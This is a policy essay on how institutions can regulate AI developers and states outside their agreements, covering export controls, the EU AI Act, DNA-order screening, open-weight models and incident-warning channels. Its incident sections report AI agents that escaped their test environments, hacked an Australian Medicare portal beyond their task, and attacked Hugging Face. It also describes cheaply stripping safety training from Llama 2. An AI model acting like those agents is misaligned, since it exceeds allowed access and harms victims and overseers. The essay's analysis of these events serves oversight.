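China can also restrict trade, because it dominates the processing of rare earths and several other minerals that electronics factories need. After the November rule, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

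In the table of ten states, retaliation that leaves each member 2 units worse off would raise the threshold from six other members to eight. Members can reduce that loss by stockpiling minerals or sharing supplies, and Pax Silica is partly meant to help them do this. An outsider might also retaliate by refusing to discuss AI safety. That had not happened by the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. According to China, Xi and Trump promised at the summit to cooperate more on AI.

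### Restrictions with no stated end

A restriction can only influence an outsider that knows how to get it lifted. Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. This does little harm for CFCs, which nobody expects to need again. But governments that limit AI will want to know when they can have its benefits, and an outsider that expects the limits to be permanent will invest in smuggling and substitutes.

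Finke recommends that members limit AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe. He would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, for example if an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up. He suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long.

Outsiders need a way to regain trade without joining. Under the Montreal Protocol, members could trade with a non-party as if it had signed, provided a meeting of the parties decided that it was obeying the controls and had the data to prove it. Under the American rule, officials consider licences "on a case-by-case basis", as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports, and there is no list of safety measures that would qualify a Chinese laboratory for one. A chip club could publish such a list, with outside testing of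 models and prompt reports of serious accidents as the top requirements, and sell a limited number of chips to any outsider that met it.

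## Reaching foreign companies and private groups through markets and suppliers

Members of an institution can set conditions on what a foreign company does, even if its home government has accepted no rules. American export officials, by contrast, decide whether a laboratory can have advanced chips largely by where it is headquartered. Members can make safety a condition of selling in their market, or put duties on the suppliers the company needs. Neither approach requires the home government's consent, because each member makes law only for its own territory. Private groups with nothing to sell are harder to influence, and members can usually reach them only through suppliers.

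### When the EU AI Act applies to a foreign developer

The European Union's AI Act sets the most ambitious conditions so far on access to a market for AI. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 2, these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. The rules therefore cover an American developer that sells access over the internet and a Chinese one that offers its model to Europeans as a free download.

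A developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there, which gives regulators someone within reach of European courts. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies and answers the regulators' questions. *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* also requires the representative to resign and tell the regulators why if it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the rules. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

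The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for developers of these models. They must test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

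The computing threshold can miss important outsiders. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (piece of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model competed with the best American ones. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for instance because it has many users or can use powerful tools. The Commission will probably have to do so often to cover efficient open-weight models.

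Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### The Commission's powers and the fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It has four main powers:

1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
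2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the source code (the European Commission's text of *Article 92*).
3. It can ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (the European Commission's text of *Article 93*).
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or ignores any of these requests.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

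Suppose the larger company makes a profit of €600 million a year in the EU, and complying costs it €100 million a year. It would lose much more by leaving the market than by complying. If it stays, the fine alone should deter it from ignoring the rules only if it expects to pay the maximum more than about once every six years. Losing the European market would cost it another €600 million every year, so the power to withdraw its model from the market is at least as strong a threat.

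European regulators have much less leverage over a company with no staff, bank accounts or paying customers in Europe. European data protection authorities have fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI about €100 million in total since 2022, and it has apparently paid almost none of it. In January 2025 Italy's authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

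### The code of practice and the first requests

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties, but it must convince the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", as TechInformed reported. That chapter is the most important one for catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path (Kroet (2025)). None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. Their absence is a bigger problem than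 xAI's partial signature, because they publish many of the best open-weight models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers, including those of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the companies, but Borak reported that the requests reached companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

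In September a European Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about tests in which their AI agents had escaped and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

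By late November the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several campaign groups and researchers who wanted the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used. The AI Office may struggle to check these declarations, because only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

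### What escapes a market condition

A developer can avoid the Act by never selling its most dangerous model. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that internal use can still count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties. But a preamble cannot extend the law beyond its articles, and a model that stays on servers in California and only helps build other models is probably outside the law.

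This gap is serious because the known escapes of 2026 happened during tests. Article 2 covers "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks out of its test environment has reached the real world, but lawyers could dispute whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. A company that plans to sell the model later has less room to argue, because it must assess risks from the model's development as well as its sale.

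Developers can also choose not to release a model in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using those models directly, while users elsewhere could download them freely. If a developer does this with a dangerous model, the EU loses its influence over the developer and gains little safety, since an attacker can use the model from another country.

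The Act also defines systemic risk by its effects in the EU, so a model sold only in Asia that helps criminals attack hospitals there would fall outside it. Some of the protection still spreads abroad. If a company tests a model before release to meet EU rules, its customers in Nairobi get the same tested model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", and finds that it is strongest when making separate versions of a product is expensive. Testing a model twice is wasteful, but filtering users' requests differently in each country is cheap, so foreign users may benefit from the EU's tests without getting all of its safeguards.

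An institution can detect whether a company's safeguards are weaker outside the market by sending its models the same dangerous requests from inside and outside. It should also track how long Europeans wait for new models. If the wait grows while safety practices elsewhere stay the same, the condition on market access is mostly keeping products out.

### Screening orders for DNA

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have checked their customers for much longer than AI companies have. Laboratories routinely order genes by submitting a sequence online, and some viruses are small enough for a skilled scientist to build from such orders. In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home in London. Several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen their orders.

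A supplier that follows the consortium's protocol first compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its software also translates the DNA into the proteins it could produce, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. A biologist reviews any close match, because harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives. The supplier also checks the customer's identity, address and institution against lists of banned buyers. If a sequence is worrying, the supplier asks how the customer plans to use it, and can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

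The consortium estimates that its members, which include the Chinese company BGI, have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The remaining 20% still matters because a customer who knows which firms don't screen orders can go straight to them. Those firms may also be cheaper and faster, since they don't pay biologists to review orders.

Tests have shown that firms that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had placed simply disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers did not make the virus, which would have required considerable further skill, but the result suggests that a supplier's promise to screen is weak evidence of safety.

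AI can make dangerous proteins harder for screening programs to recognise. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere (2025) used protein-design tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins with unfamiliar sequences, and screening programs missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, the researchers gave the programs' makers time to update them. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers tested only the software and didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would be harmful.

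A customer can also divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Suppliers could catch this by comparing suspicious orders, but they don't want competitors to see their customers' research. They might solve this by sending encrypted sequences to a shared screening service, such as the free one offered by the Swiss foundation SecureDNA. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, also gives away screening software, which removes part of the cost for a small supplier outside the consortium. Laboratories can also avoid suppliers' screening by making DNA on benchtop machines, unless the manufacturers build screening into them.

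The law on screening is still patchy. No treaty requires it, although Security Council resolution 1540 obliges states to keep biological weapons away from private groups. A 2024 American framework made federal research money conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen, so even foreign suppliers had a reason to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for suppliers selling in the EU. This would have a wider effect than the American framework because it would cover private customers as well as researchers with government grants.

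### Suppliers that can refuse a private group

Suppliers' refusals matter most against private groups, which rarely make everything they need. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post using a false letterhead. The supplier sent them, but its staff became suspicious when he rang to complain that they were late. Police found the vials in his car. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime at the time, so prosecutors charged him with fraud, and Congress passed a law the next year to control transfers of dangerous pathogens.

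A group planning an attack with AI today might need several suppliers, each of which could notice something.

| Supplier | What it can check | How a group could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling access to an AI model | Identity, payments and the requests themselves | Use another company's model or an open-weight one |
| Cloud company renting out chips | Identity, payments and how much compute a customer uses | Rent small amounts from several companies, or buy a server |
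| DNA supplier | Identity, institution and the sequence | Order from a firm that does not screen |

Companies that sell access to a model are in the best position to stop misuse, because they can read suspicious requests and close the account. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic closed the accounts only after the thefts. Cloud companies usually promise not to look at what their customers run. They could detect a group training a large model more easily than one using a finished model, because training takes far more compute.

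A group that one supplier refuses can try another. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls this "safety arbitrage" and suggests that the United States and China agree on common safeguards for their models, so that neither country's models are easier to misuse. He also proposes that they share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. Even rivals could share this information, since neither government wants a terrorist group to have a pathogen. They could start by sharing the method a group used but not its name, which would let companies recognise a second attempt without giving a foreign government a list of suspects.

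Such a list will sometimes include innocent people, because a student in a poor country may have no credit card and a small laboratory may look like a front company. The Aum Shinrikyo sect, by contrast, bought chemicals for its weapons through front companies that looked legitimate. Institutions should give refused customers a quick way to appeal, and judge suppliers partly by how they treat test orders from honest but unusual buyers.

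### Why nobody can recall a published model

These refusals don't work against a group that already has the weights. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, people copy the files to their own machines within hours. In early 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within about a week, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. If the European Commission ordered a recall, the developer and large websites could delete their files, but the copies on private computers would still work.

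Retraining such a model to stop refusing harmful requests is also cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, using one chip and examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. A licence that forbids misuse does not deter someone who is already planning a murder.

A better safeguard may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of small models with about 7 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about such biology, but about as well on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even with 300 million tokens of additional training. But they could still use a dangerous document pasted into the conversation,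 and larger models may be able to work out what is missing.

### Should governments restrict publication?

The main argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a model later but cannot withdraw one it has published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model published now would bring society 10 units of benefit a year for three years, but has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that causes 2,000 units of harm. The expected value of publishing immediately is 30 − 40, or −10 units. Waiting six months loses 5 units of benefit. If tests in that time would catch 80% of dangerous models, and the developer keeps those private, expected harm falls from 40 units to 8, and waiting is worth about +17 units.

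This depends heavily on what others have already published. If an equally capable model is freely available, an attacker gains little from another. If that cuts the expected harm by nine tenths, publishing now is worth 26 units and waiting about 24. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies of open models should measure this marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with existing technology. They found that most studies of misuse had not done so. The US Commerce Department used a similar test that July and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should keep watching.

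Open models also have safety benefits. Independent researchers can examine them without a company's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records abroad. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A ban on open models would leave only a few companies and governments with the most capable systems, which may also be dangerous.

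Marginal risk is a good standard for judging a single release, but it can justify a series of releases that together add a lot of danger. If each developer publishes a model only 5% more dangerous than the last, 15 releases roughly double the danger, even though each developer added little. Governments should therefore also set a fixed limit on how dangerous a published model can be. For biological weapons, the limit could rule out publishing any model that lets a novice do in tests what previously required an expert. For cyberattacks, delaying publication may be enough.

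A limit that only American and European developers observed would mostly send users to Chinese models. The EU can impose duties on the developer of a Chinese open-weight model with systemic risk, but that developer may have nothing in Europe to lose. The cloud companies and model-hosting websites that make the model easy to use often have business there, so members could require the large ones to offer only models that have passed a published test for dangerous capabilities. Skilled attackers could still get the files elsewhere, but a developer that wanted European businesses to use its model would have a reason to have it tested before publishing the weights.

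## Getting warning and help when an outsider's system causes harm

Tests and conditions on market access will miss some dangerous systems. A government that belongs to no AI agreement may learn that a model built by one of its own companies is attacking hospitals abroad. The victims need to know which system is responsible, how it got in and who can switch it off. An institution can try to arrange in advance for outside governments to share this information, even if they have rejected all its other rules.

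### Why an outsider would agree to give warning

An outsider can promise to report accidents without limiting what it builds, and the promise makes other governments less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. In 1971, in the middle of their arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war.

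Suppose a government finds a rival country's AI agent inside its power grid and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. It expects the rival to send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 10% of attacks. (These numbers are invented.) If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to 3%. If none arrives, it rises to 53%, so silence is more alarming once a warning channel exists. But if the rival sent a false warning with every attack, the chance after a warning would be about 24%, and the warning would not reassure the government. A useful warning therefore includes something the victim can check, such as the agent's logs or a shutdown it can observe.

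Reporting an accident reveals that a project exists, roughly what its systems can do and how its controls failed. For that reason, a secret military programme will probably stay silent whatever its government has promised, and these arrangements work best for accidents at known companies.

### What an arrangement has to settle

"Incident" is the hardest term to agree on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. Under that definition, an agent that escapes without causing such harm might not count. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about the likely threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected unauthorised access by an autonomous agent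 to be enough, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

Governments also have to decide who reports incidents. An outsider's government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, so Triolo thinks the United States and China would each first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. An international arrangement could call for a short message within a day and a fuller account later, so that nobody has to wait for a complete investigation.

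The warning must also reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised the rocket was heading away from Russia.

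Those who receive a warning should agree to keep technical details from criminals who might copy the attack, but they need permission to share enough for other likely victims to protect themselves. The parties should also list in advance the help they can offer. An outsider can help most by stopping the system and handing over its logs. Other governments can send investigators or give the victim access to AI models that find and repair software flaws.

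### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of public models, had been given the task of researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages that the government later gave parliament. They show how long the news took to reach anyone who could respond.

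OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

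| Delay | Dates (Australian time) | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of agents during tests |
| OpenAI knew but Australia did not | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A duty to notify |
| The news had not reached the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A contact point with staff at all hours |

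Under a duty to notify within 72 hours, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. This would not have prevented the breach, but Services Australia could have closed the hole that much sooner, before someone with worse intentions found it. The wording of the duty would also have mattered. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified, and even if it had, the report would have gone to California rather than Australia.

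A duty to notify could not have shortened the first delay, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. This delay probably also did the most harm, because if OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had about three weeks to tighten its tests before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Australian agency was also slow to respond. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency's security staff, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting.

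The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which recently let it tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If such prompt warnings become normal, it will be more because of monitoring than because of any reporting rule.

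### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a detailed report on 26 August, as did two outside research groups, METR and Redwood.

The public therefore heard of this attack within days, whereas the quieter Medicare breach stayed secret for three months. Hugging Face is also an American company, so there was little risk of anyone treating the attack as an act of war. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the four days between its announcement and OpenAI's discovery could have been very dangerous. An official in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents attacking from American servers, and nobody in Washington could have explained why.

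### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computer systems.

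After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced an agreement to create a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the system was not super intelligent.

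Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". His government opposes global rules on AI but still accepted a warning channel with its main rival.

The AI dialogue between China and the United States is part of their trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both, and they held a first session of the dialogue in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the channel powerful sponsors, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could halt it. China cancelled or suspended several lines of communication after the US House speaker visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United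 States shot down a Chinese balloon.

On 10 November Bessent said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither article on the summit mentions the direct line.

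Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. The public statements from Shenzhen did not settle either point, name the offices that would answer a call, set a deadline or promise any help. The governments may have agreed on some of this privately. If they have not, they still have only an intention to build the channel.

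### What a line between two powers leaves out

Even a perfect channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, because neither country would have had any duty to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Two powers might also prefer to settle an embarrassing accident quietly while its effects spread to other countries.

An institution could ask the United States and China to pass on within a day any warning that concerns a third country. It could also run a contact list for everyone else. The UN has kept a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents since 2024, and states could add AI contacts to it without a new treaty. China might support this, since it wants the UN to lead on AI governance.

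Many governments have few reporting systems to connect to such a list. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The conventions after Chernobyl

When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing. It announced the accident publicly on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms with contaminated shoes. By the end of September, IAEA members had adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance.

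The notification convention applies when a release of radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask any other party for help. That party must promptly say whether it can help, and the requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory.

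India, Israel and Pakistan have refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all three joined the notification convention within a few years. This is the best evidence that states rejecting limits on a technology may still promise to warn of accidents. The Soviet Union ratified the convention before the end of 1986. North Korea signed it but has never ratified it.

The assistance system has a good record. In 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died from the radiation. The IAEA helped bring in foreign doctors and equipment. It has since built a register of the teams and equipment that countries are willing to lend.

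The record on notification is weaker. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no state reported an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, most probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied this. Too little reached other countries to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source.

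The convention lets the state with the most to hide judge whether an accident matters abroad. An AI agreement would work better with a notification trigger that requires less judgement. For example, it could require parties to give notice whenever an AI agent enters a computer system abroad without permission, even if it does no harm.

### Acting on unofficial reports

The World Health Organization (WHO) can act on an outbreak before a government reports it. China concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, and states responded by revising the International Health Regulations in 2005. A state must now notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. Article 9 also lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. WHO then asks the government to verify the report, and the government must give at least an initial reply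 within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies this.

WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority and a report on ProMED, a disease-alert service. WHO asked China for verification the next day. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow, and WHO issued a public alert on 5 January. WHO could not compel China to share more data, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that it could have done so on 22 January, and that many governments then did too little in February.

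So the power to use unofficial reports probably led to an earlier first alert, but much of the time gained was then lost. The power is still well suited to dealing with outsiders because it does not depend on their consent. An AI institution could accept reports from victims, researchers and employees, give the developer 24 hours to respond, and warn other countries if it got no satisfactory answer.

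The American withdrawal from WHO shows what such an institution would lose if a major power left. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after losing its largest donor. It can still learn of an American outbreak from state health departments, hospitals and the press. But lawyers disagree about whether the Health Regulations still bind the United States, so WHO may have no right to an answer when it asks the US government to verify a report. It would then have to assess rumours with less help from some of the world's best laboratories.

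### Silence for fear of liability

A company that reports an accident gives evidence to anyone who wants to punish it. After the Medicare breach, Australia began considering criminal liability for AI companies that fail to prevent certain violations, according to Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026). Such a law may make companies more careful, but it could also make them less willing to report accidents.

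Suppose a company loses 100 units if a breach becomes known, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover it. The company loses 100 units if it reports the breach, but only 20 on average if it stays silent. Halving the punishment for companies that report is not enough, because they would still lose 50. If the law also adds a penalty of more than 150 units for concealment, the average loss from staying silent rises above 50, so the company loses less by reporting.

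AI regulators could encourage companies to report harm early by promising not to treat an early notice as an admission of fault. American aviation has long had a similar policy. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to a programme run by NASA within ten days usually escapes a penalty. AI regulators should still make companies pay for the damage, or the victims would bear the cost of encouraging companies to report.

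### Finding the failures in an exercise

The IAEA regularly tests the 1986 conventions. Its simplest exercises check whether each country's contact point answers. In the largest, governments respond to a simulated severe accident. More than 75 countries took part in one that Romania hosted in June 2025.

An AI institution could start by sending an unannounced message in the middle of the night to the address each government has given it, then recording when someone read it and when a senior official heard about it. By this measure, Services Australia took almost 36 hours and the Prime Minister's office nine days.

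To test a definition, the organisers could give officials in several countries the same 20 fictional incidents and ask them separately which they would report. The list should include near misses and a case like the Medicare breach, in which an agent saw private files but did no obvious damage. If the answers differ widely, the governments do not yet agree on what the definition means.

Fear of liability is harder to reproduce in an exercise because nobody faces legal penalties. Companies should at least involve the lawyers who would have to approve a real notice. The organisers could tell half the companies that regulators cannot use an early notice against them, and see whether that half reports sooner.

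Outsiders may refuse to join a large exercise but agree to test a hotline. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, sent each other test messages every hour, sometimes using passages of literature. The United States and China could start exchanging test messages before they agree on what counts as an AI incident.

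## Obliging or stopping an outsider that refuses

A government that ignores warnings, declines every offer and can tolerate trade restrictions still has some duties it never agreed to. Other states can appeal to those duties, and the UN Security Council can sometimes add new ones. If neither changes the outsider's behavior, its opponents may try to stop its AI project through sabotage or force.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

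In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another. The rule has since become part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A government must take reasonable care ("due diligence") to prevent significant harm to other states from activities it controls, including those of private companies. A government that takes such care does not break the rule if an accident happens anyway.

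In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to greenhouse gases, in an opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The Court found that customary obligations are the same for every state. It disagreed with some high-emitting countries, which had argued that the climate treaties take precedence in defining what states owe, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). A non-party may count as meeting its obligations if it cooperates as fully as the parties do, but otherwise it "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, it therefore lost some treaty duties but kept the customary ones.

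The Court found that states must make good-faith efforts towards some form of collective action, but it did not require them to conclude a treaty. It also found that they must assess particularly significant projects in advance and sometimes notify and consult the states at risk.

The basic duty of care probably covers AI, because an agent that shuts down a hospital abroad harms people there, as fumes do. The Court's stricter findings are harder to apply to AI, because the customary duty to cooperate that it identified concerns the environment. The Court also used the climate treaties, which nearly every state has joined, to work out what the duty of care requires. AI has no such treaty, so nobody can say what would count as "equivalent" cooperation by a non-party.

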